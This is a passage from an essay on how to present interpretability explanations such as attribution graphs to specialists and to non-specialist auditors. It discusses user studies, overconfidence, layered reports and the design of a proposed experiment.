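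Nine of the ten who completed the exercise nevertheless found something potentially interesting. One student entered a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in some intermediate layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student still wasn't sure how to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour. An auditor would face the same difficulty, because developers usually make claims about general behaviour, which a striking example doesn't establish.

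A pilot version, tested on ten more philosophy students, scored 51.9 out of 100 for usability, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The researchers then moved much of the instructor's guidance into the tool.

The main study randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive web page that explains the components of a language model and runs the small model GPT-2. Participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

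| Measure | PatchLens (32) | Transformer Explainer (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct, out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Mental demand, median, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mentioned trouble navigating the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

The knowledge results make a sizeable advantage for PatchLens unlikely but leave open whether Transformer Explainer taught more. PatchLens users got 1.2 fewer questions right than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from 2.8 fewer to 0.3 more. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 3 questions, so the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations. This is close to the average effects in the 2025 meta-analysis of expertise reversal, but the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 standard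 deviations or more.

Some of the gap may come from one test question that used the word "weights" in all its answer choices, a term the PatchLens tutorial never introduces. Without that question, the gap falls to 0.9 out of 12. The researchers also excluded six people, for reasons such as changing their answers to get past the screening questions. If those six are included, the gap on all 13 questions is 0.5.

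The difference in prompts is large, at 21 people against 1. An auditor who can try new examples doesn't have to rely on the ones a developer selected. But each unit of the PatchLens tutorial suggested that learners try their own prompt, and the tool shows nothing until someone enters one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Lincroft and colleagues themselves think that people explore when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask. Many participants reused the tutorial's questions with new content, such as a favourite pet in place of a favourite colour. That is a reasonable start, but an auditor would also have to invent tests that the developer hadn't thought of.

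PatchLens users reported lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users (p = .009), although both groups' medians were high. As with the Shakespeare ratings, one score can't show whether PatchLens reduced extraneous load or its users attempted less. The comments suggest that the tools were difficult in different ways, with PatchLens users complaining more about operating the grid and Transformer Explainer users more about technical terms.

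The study can't show an expertise reversal because it had no specialist group. Researchers might find the draggable grid slow, or might like it as much as the novices did. The study also had no prose-only condition, so participants might have learned more from a page of plain text than from either tool. Because the tools covered different content, even a clear difference in scores would not have isolated the effect of format. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much anyone learned.

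Another limitation for overseers and auditors is that participants answered questions about how language models work in general. They did not have to decide whether an explanation of a model's behaviour was right or supported a claim.

### Misplaced confidence

PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, although they answered only 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for Transformer Explainer users. When Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to the same scale as the scores, PatchLens users rated themselves above their actual accuracy on six of nine topics, and Transformer Explainer users on only one. The conversion is arbitrary, since it treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as 50% correct, and the researchers did not test the pattern statistically. But overseers particularly need to understand two of the topics with the largest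 gaps, which were how a confident model differs from a correct one and how producing a statement differs from retrieving it.

Earlier research found over-trust among laypeople and professionals. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists relied too much on interpretability tools and applied their output beyond what the methods could support. Schuff and colleagues found that ordinary users assumed that highlighted parts of an input caused a prediction, even when the model had not relied on them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Participants who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the wrong ones.

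Those studies used simpler explanations than circuits. A newer study, *Neural Transparency* (2025), tested a visualisation of how a chatbot's standing instructions affect activity inside the model. Participants trusted the system more after using the visualisation, but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The researchers argue that people gained trust from seeing measurable evidence of the process, without an inflated sense of control, and that such transparency supports informed consent.

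That may be good enough for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. But an overseer should trust a system more only if they have better grounds for expecting it to behave acceptably, and these participants didn't feel they had any. Their predictions might still have improved without their noticing, which confidence ratings can't measure. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents another tool for making model internals easier to understand, has a similar limitation because its user study collected only subjective ratings after short sessions.

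People may also transfer their trust in a presenter to the explanation. Several students in the PatchLens workshop had no opinion of interpretability techniques, or said they trusted the logit lens because of their interaction with the facilitators. An official who hears about a circuit from a respected researcher is in a similar position. Relying on a trustworthy expert is often sensible, but it doesn't mean the official has understood or checked the graph.

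One remedy is to warn readers, as Article 14 does by requiring that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe such provisions as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness may not be enough. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, in which a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting incorrect recommendations, but did make them ignore more of the correct ones. In a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop made participants more accurate at judging a model's responses. A general warning may just make people more suspicious, while practice in judging answers could help them recognise the bad ones. However, these are only two studies, and they differed in other ways besides length.

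### Separate accounts or one shared record

Specialists already know the limits that novices need explained, so a developer could write a separate account for each group. The two groups may also want different content. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that people without machine-learning expertise prioritized a simpler model that imitates the whole system, while machine-learning experts focused on how the system was built and on its intermediate outputs.

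But people can want a format they don't understand, as the user studies of AI explanations showed. There is also no direct evidence that specialists do worse when a circuit explanation contains text for novices. They might lose only the few seconds it takes to skip a paragraph. Job titles are also a poor guide to knowledge, so a developer who writes one version for auditors and another for researchers will send some people the wrong one.

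Critics of separate accounts can also argue that simplification hides uncertainty. "The model works out the state and then names its capital" is short and clear, but it overstates what the researchers found. It omits the shortcut, the pruned influences and the fact that the label "Texas" is only approximate, so an auditor who receives only that sentence can't tell what to question.

A defender can reply that most of these limits are easy to state in plain words. "Researchers tested this on one question, and the model also used a shortcut" is no harder to read than the overstated version. Giving everyone the specialist's graph would not convey the uncertainty to novices, because they can't tell from it what is missing.

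This reply is convincing about format, but it assumes that the writer wants to include the limits. A developer has an incentive to leave out those that weaken its case, and a reader who can't interpret the full record won't notice. The position of a caveat may matter too. Lincroft and colleagues tried to put the limits of each technique beside its results because they expected readers not to connect a separate caveat with those results. They did not test this, though the experiments on split attention give it some support.

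Separate accounts can also become inconsistent. Suppose researchers discover that the features they had labelled "Texas" respond to southern cities in general, and correct the graph. The summary that officials received last year would still have the old label. Even two versions of a single report need to be checked against each other. In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one in content, though not necessarily word for word, and said it would publish a new review if any differences materially affected its opinions.

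That works for one report with a dedicated reviewer. It would be much harder for thousands of circuit graphs, each with a summary for a different audience. Dates and numbered claims would help readers trace a summary back to its evidence. Software could rewrite the summaries whenever a graph changed, but someone would still have to check them, since errors in fluent text can be hard to spot.

A shared record also helps people with different jobs discuss the same finding. If the atlas editor reports that the model keeps naming states instead of capitals, an auditor needs to connect this to the group of features that the researchers suspect. The auditor can do this easily if both accounts use the label "state name bias", but not if the editor's account calls it "a geography error".

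These objections apply to a simplified account that circulates without access to the fuller version, and they don't rule out separate presentations of the same evidence. Layered presentation, in which a reader starts with a summary and opens more detail when needed, would meet most of them unless the detail is confidential. A policymaker who traces METR's conclusions to their source will sometimes find redacted text, so the summary has to state what is missing and which conclusions depend on it.

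## Choosing a format when readers differ

A developer planning a layered report still has to decide what to print on the graph, what to leave out and what to put behind a click. The experiments on wiring diagrams, glossaries and flowcharts suggest an order for these decisions. Nobody has tested that order on attribution graphs, so the advice below about circuit explanations is inferred from those experiments.

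### From the reader to the page

The writer should start with the reader's task, because it determines what evidence the reader needs in any format. The writer then has to judge the reader's knowledge of the subject separately from their knowledge of the notation. The writer can then ask whether this reader would understand the graph without the text, and the text without the graph.

If neither the graph nor the text makes sense alone, the text belongs on the graph, beside the parts it describes. If the graph is enough, Kalyuga advises omitting any text that only repeats what it shows. If the text is enough, the graph can go in an appendix. That would suit the atlas editor, who only needs to know where to expect mistakes.

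Few explanations are entirely essential or redundant, so the writer has to ask whether readers need each sentence. The Dallas explanation, for example, might have two readers. One is an interpretability researcher who reads attribution graphs every week but hasn't seen this one, and wants to check that the "Texas" step is real. The other is an auditor who trained as an accountant, has never read an attribution graph, and has to judge the developer's claim that the model works out capitals from the state.

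| Content | Researcher | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels such as "Texas" | On the graph | On the graph, with a note that each is a rough summary |
| What an arrow means | No text | Beside the first arrow |
| The route that skips "Texas" | No text, since the arrow shows it | Beside the arrow, with a note that it counts against the claim |
| The California swap | Result beside "Texas" | Result beside "Texas", with the reason it matters |
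| Influences missing from the drawing | Completeness score | A plain sentence next to the claim |
| Example texts behind each label | All of them, one click away | Two or three on the page, the rest one click away |

Both readers get the result of the California swap, which the drawing doesn't show. The auditor's version is longer, mostly because it also explains how to read the graph and what the evidence implies.

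If the writer can't tell how much a reader knows, it is safer to keep the text. In the diagram experiments, leaving out the text hurt novices more than including it hurt trained readers. But a writer who reads these graphs every day may no longer notice that "say a capital" needs explaining, so a way of checking would help.

### Testing what a reader knows

Kalyuga and Sweller based a quick test on the observation that experts skip steps. They showed students a problem for a limited time and asked only for the first step of the solution. Given a/b = c, for instance, a beginner might multiply both sides by b, while a student with the whole procedure in long-term memory would write a = cb immediately. According to Kalyuga's review, the results in algebra, geometry and arithmetic word problems had correlations as high as 0.92 with those of traditional tests. The quick tests took as little as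 a fifth of the time.

A graph has no single solution path, so another of Kalyuga's methods may suit it better. In rapid verification, students see possible steps one at a time and quickly judge whether each is correct. Kalyuga compared the scores with video recordings of the same students solving problems and explaining their reasoning aloud. The correlation was 0.71 for problems about motion and 0.75 for transforming the graphs of equations, and the quick tests took about a third of the time. At 0.71, the quick test accounts for about half the variation in the longer assessment. That is good enough to sort a group roughly, but some people would get the wrong format.

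A test for circuit graphs might show someone the labelled Dallas graph for half a minute, then ask whether each of four statements is true or false. "Without the Texas group, 'Dallas' would have no route to 'Austin'" is false because the shortcut still connects them. "'Say a capital' is an instruction in the prompt" is also false. "An influence missing from the drawing may still exist" is true because researchers prune the graph. "The graph shows how the model answers questions about Georgia" is false because the graph covers only one prompt. Someone who guessed would get all four right one time in sixteen.

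These statements test knowledge of the notation and the method behind it. A developer would need other questions to find out what the reader knows about language models, and would have to check both sets against a longer assessment. Few officials would agree to take a test before reading a report, but the developer could test a sample of similar readers beforehand.

### Withdrawing support as knowledge grows

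Someone who will read many graphs could start with graphs that include all the notes, then see fewer notes over time. Educational psychologists call this fading. With a five-step worked example, a teacher might first show every step, then leave the last one for the student to complete, then the last two.

In a 2005 dissertation that Kalyuga reviews, Jana Reisslein varied how quickly worked steps were faded out for engineering freshmen learning to analyse electrical circuits. One group had a step removed with each new example, another had a step removed with every second example, and a third went straight to solving problems. On a later test, students who started with more knowledge did better after either of the quicker transitions, while those who started with less did better after the slow one.

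The pace of removing support can also depend on how each student is doing. The Chartered College of Teaching article describes a study by Nückles and colleagues in which psychology students kept learning journals. Prompts helped at first, but in the second half of the semester, students with prompts learned no more than those without and put in less effort. When the researchers gradually removed the prompts based on each student's performance, those students did better than students who kept the prompts throughout.

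Kalyuga and Sweller combined fading with rapid tests in a computer tutorial on algebra for high-school students. A first-step test determined how much help each student got at the start. At each later stage, the tutorial replaced more of the worked steps with steps for the student to solve. The result of another rapid test then determined whether the student moved on or repeated the stage.

In these experiments, control students either worked through the same stages as a partner in the adaptive group, whether or not those stages suited them, or studied all the tasks. In the 2004 experiment, students who used the adaptive tutorial improved more from pretest to posttest than control students did (d = 0.46). On a test marked out of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, that would be a difference of about 1.8 points.

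In 2005 Kalyuga and Sweller added ratings of difficulty. They measured efficiency by dividing each student's performance by the rating, so a student who scored 6 would have an efficiency of 3 if they rated the task 2, but only 1 if they rated it 6. The adaptive group gained more in both knowledge (0.55) and efficiency (0.69). These results overlap, because performance is part of the efficiency measure.

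The ratings may not be worth collecting. In a 2006 tutorial on motion problems, Kalyuga compared adaptation based on rapid verification alone with adaptation that also used ratings. Both reduced study time and difficulty compared with a fixed course, and they did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that adaptive courses work for school problems with right answers, but weaker evidence for removing text from diagrams. Students in the adaptive group had to pass a test before moving on, so some of their advantage may have come from repeating stages they hadn't mastered rather than from getting less help as they improved.

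Fading would suit a trainee auditor who works through fifty graphs better than one who reads two reports a year. The trainee could lose the note on arrows after interpreting arrows correctly in several graphs. It is harder to decide whether to remove warnings about a graph's limits. A reader may know that a graph covers only one prompt and still forget it when looking at a clear and convincing drawing, so it seems wise to keep the warning even though it repeats what the reader already knows.

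### One explanation for several readers

A published report can't adapt to each reader in this way. Its writer can produce separate documents for different readers, a single document with text that readers can switch off, or a layered document that leads from a summary to the full graph.

Separate documents work best when the groups have different tasks and the writer knows who is in each. The researcher and the auditor above could each have a page with no unnecessary sentences. This approach fails when someone receives the wrong version, and critics of separate accounts point out that the versions can also become inconsistent over time.

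Switchable text lets experts hide the notes and novices keep them on in the same document, but this only works if readers know what they need. Kalyuga describes the research on giving learners control as inconclusive, with more negative results than positive ones, and argues that people can manage their own learning only once they know enough about the subject.

*Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability* (Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues, 2025) combined 217 studies of university students, mostly in medicine, learning from simulations. The table shows how much the students learned, in units similar to d, depending on who decided what help they got. The order of the tasks was fixed in all these studies.

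| Who chose the help | Less knowledgeable (studies) | More knowledgeable (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since everyone got the same | 0.68 (38) | 0.93 (36) |
| The system | 0.92 (9) | 1.02 (6) |
| The learner | 0.27 (2) | 1.33 (2) |

The bottom row is consistent with novices choosing badly and experts choosing well, but it rests on two studies in each column. Across all students, help chosen by the system was barely more effective than the same help for everyone (0.98 against 0.92), and the difference was not significant. Some evidence also favours choice. In a study of air traffic control training by Salden and colleagues, trainees who chose their own tasks did about as well as those whose tasks the system chose, and both groups did better than trainees with a fixed sequence.

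A compromise is to let readers choose but give them advice. A page could ask the four questions about the Dallas graph and recommend that anyone who gets one wrong keep the notes on. The notes should be visible at first, because novices may not realise that hidden notes exist, and experts can hide them with one click. The switch should hide only notes on how to read graphs in general. If it also hid a warning that this particular graph has an unusually large number of error nodes, specialists would miss information that their expertise couldn't have given them.

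Layers spare readers from having to assess their own expertise at the outset. *Improving the Effectiveness of Visual Representations in Requirements Engineering* (Moody, Heymans and Matulevicius, 2009) cites experiments in which dividing diagrams into modules and levels of detail improved non-specialists' understanding by more than 50%. Those experiments concerned data models, and the figure doesn't show whether experts benefited too.

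The simplified Dallas graph has eight nodes (three tokens and five supernodes). This fits the common guideline of about seven elements per diagram, give or take two, whereas even a heavily pruned graph can have dozens of nodes. The guideline is crude because a specialist may see several nodes as one familiar pattern.

Readers of a layered document may stop at the summary, so every layer has to include the main evidence against its own claim. Layers can also slow specialists down if they have to go through the summary each time, but a direct link to the full graph would solve this. A layered document with notes that readers can hide seems the best default for a mixed audience, with separate documents for groups whose tasks really differ.

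### Different symbols for experts and novices

These arrangements change the text around a graph but keep its symbols. In *The “Physics” of Notations*, Moody (2009) proposed changing the symbols as well. Software engineers usually draw a given kind of diagram in the same notation for everyone, which Moody called "visual monolinguism". Moody recommended different visual dialects for different tasks and audiences. Moody's reasons included the expertise reversal effect and the fact that novices have more trouble telling symbols apart and have to make an effort to remember what they mean.

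The notation i*, which shows how people and organisations depend on one another to achieve their goals, is one candidate for a novice dialect. According to *On the Impact of Semantic Transparency* (2025), novices understand i* poorly, as they do most notations of this kind. Moody and colleagues counted 17 symbols in it, almost three times as many as people can easily tell apart. They suggested symbols that hint at their meaning, such as a football for a goal, but noted in a footnote that i* would then probably need separate "rugby" and "soccer" dialects.

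An attribution graph has only a few kinds of symbol, so a separate notation for novices would help less than it would in a diagram with many. A novice version could replace the label "say Austin" with "makes 'Austin' more likely" and use different colours for arrows that raise and lower a feature's activity. More suggestive symbols could mislead readers. For example, a small map of Texas would be easy to recognise, but it would make a rough label look exact. Novices who became specialists would also have to learn the specialist notation.

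Moody's principles also conflict with one another. One is that text and graphics together are more effective than either alone, but the expertise reversal effect suggests this may not be true for experts.

Practitioners see only a modest need for separate dialects of a notation for experts and novices. In *Using Visual Notations with Modeling Experts or Novices*, van der Linden (2017) asked 84 people who use modeling diagrams at work to rate the importance of Moody's nine principles, once for an audience of experts and once for one that included novices. About 70% considered it important that symbols suggest their meaning when the audience was experts, and about 85% when it included novices.

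Ratings of four principles differed significantly between the two audiences, but with nine comparisons some differences are likely to arise by chance. Only the differences for suggestive symbols and for having different dialects would pass a strict correction for this. The respondents were also experts guessing what novices need, a common weakness in this field. *User involvement in applications of the PoN*, a review of how people have applied Moody's theory, reports that designers rarely involve the intended users in setting requirements or evaluating the result.

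### The missing experiment

A direct test would need both specialists and non-specialists in reading attribution graphs. Researchers would randomly give half of each group a labelled graph alone and the other half the same graph with explanatory text next to its parts. Everyone would also get the results of experiments such as the California swap, so that the text contained nothing a specialist couldn't infer. Otherwise, the half with text would also have more evidence.

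The graphs would have to be new, because many specialists already know the Dallas example. Each would come with a claim about the model, and some claims would be wrong, for instance because they ignored a shortcut. The main score would be how often participants judged the claims correctly. Their time would be recorded but not limited, because the fixed 45 seconds in the cutting-speed experiment made its result hard to interpret. A short test beforehand would measure their knowledge of the subject and of the notation.

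The sample size depends on what the researchers want to show. Suppose text helps non-specialists by 0.505 standard deviations and harms specialists by 0.428, the averages in the meta-analysis that Learning & the Brain summarises. With n people per format, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.80 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 to bring the chance up to 80%.

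The researchers would therefore need n = 2 × (2.80 / 0.428)², or about 86 specialists per format, to show that text harms specialists. The same formula gives about 62 per format for the benefit to non-specialists.

Showing that the effect of text differs between the groups, which is called an interaction, takes fewer people. An interaction compares two differences, which increases the standard error to √(4/n), but the two effects point in opposite directions, so their sizes add up to 0.933. That gives n = 4 × (2.80 / 0.933)², or about 36 people in each of the four cells.

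| What the study should show | Effect | People per cell | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of text differs between groups | 0.933 | 36 | 72 |
| Text helps non-specialists | 0.505 | 62 | None |
| Text harms specialists | 0.428 | 86 | 172 |

The smaller study might not settle whether to hide text from specialists. An interaction would also appear if text helped non-specialists a great deal and made no difference to specialists, and then there would be little reason to hide it from anyone. With 36 people per cell, the study would have only about a 44% chance of detecting the harm to specialists, and about a one in four chance of finding a full reversal, meaning both a significant benefit to non-specialists and a significant harm to specialists. Even with 62 non-specialists and 86 specialists per format, the chance of finding a full reversal is 64%.

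If the true harm is half as large, the researchers would need four times as many specialists, about 343 per format. With 86 per format, the margin of error would be about 0.3 either way, so a result close to zero would still make harm as large as the average in education unlikely.

Non-specialists are comparatively easy to recruit. Nyberg and colleagues found 124 people online for their study of Bayesian networks. Finding 172 people who regularly read attribution graphs is much harder. Anthropic published the method only in 2025, and we can't tell how many people read the graphs well from the number of graphs people have made. Many of the best readers probably work for the companies that publish these explanations, so their employers would have to give them time to take part and might have an interest in the result.

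One solution is to give each specialist both formats, with different graphs and in random order. Comparing each person's two scores removes much of the variation between people. If specialists' scores with the two formats had a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 43 specialists instead of 172. People usually remember what they learned from the first format when they see the second. That should matter little for specialists, since the text would tell them nothing new, but non-specialists would learn the notation from it, so they should see only one format.

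Another option is to train novices to become specialists, as Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller did with their apprentices. Researchers could recruit people who have never seen an attribution graph and train a randomly chosen half for several weeks. The groups would then differ in training but not in ability or profession. However, like the apprentice studies, the experiment could overstate the harm to people with years of practice.
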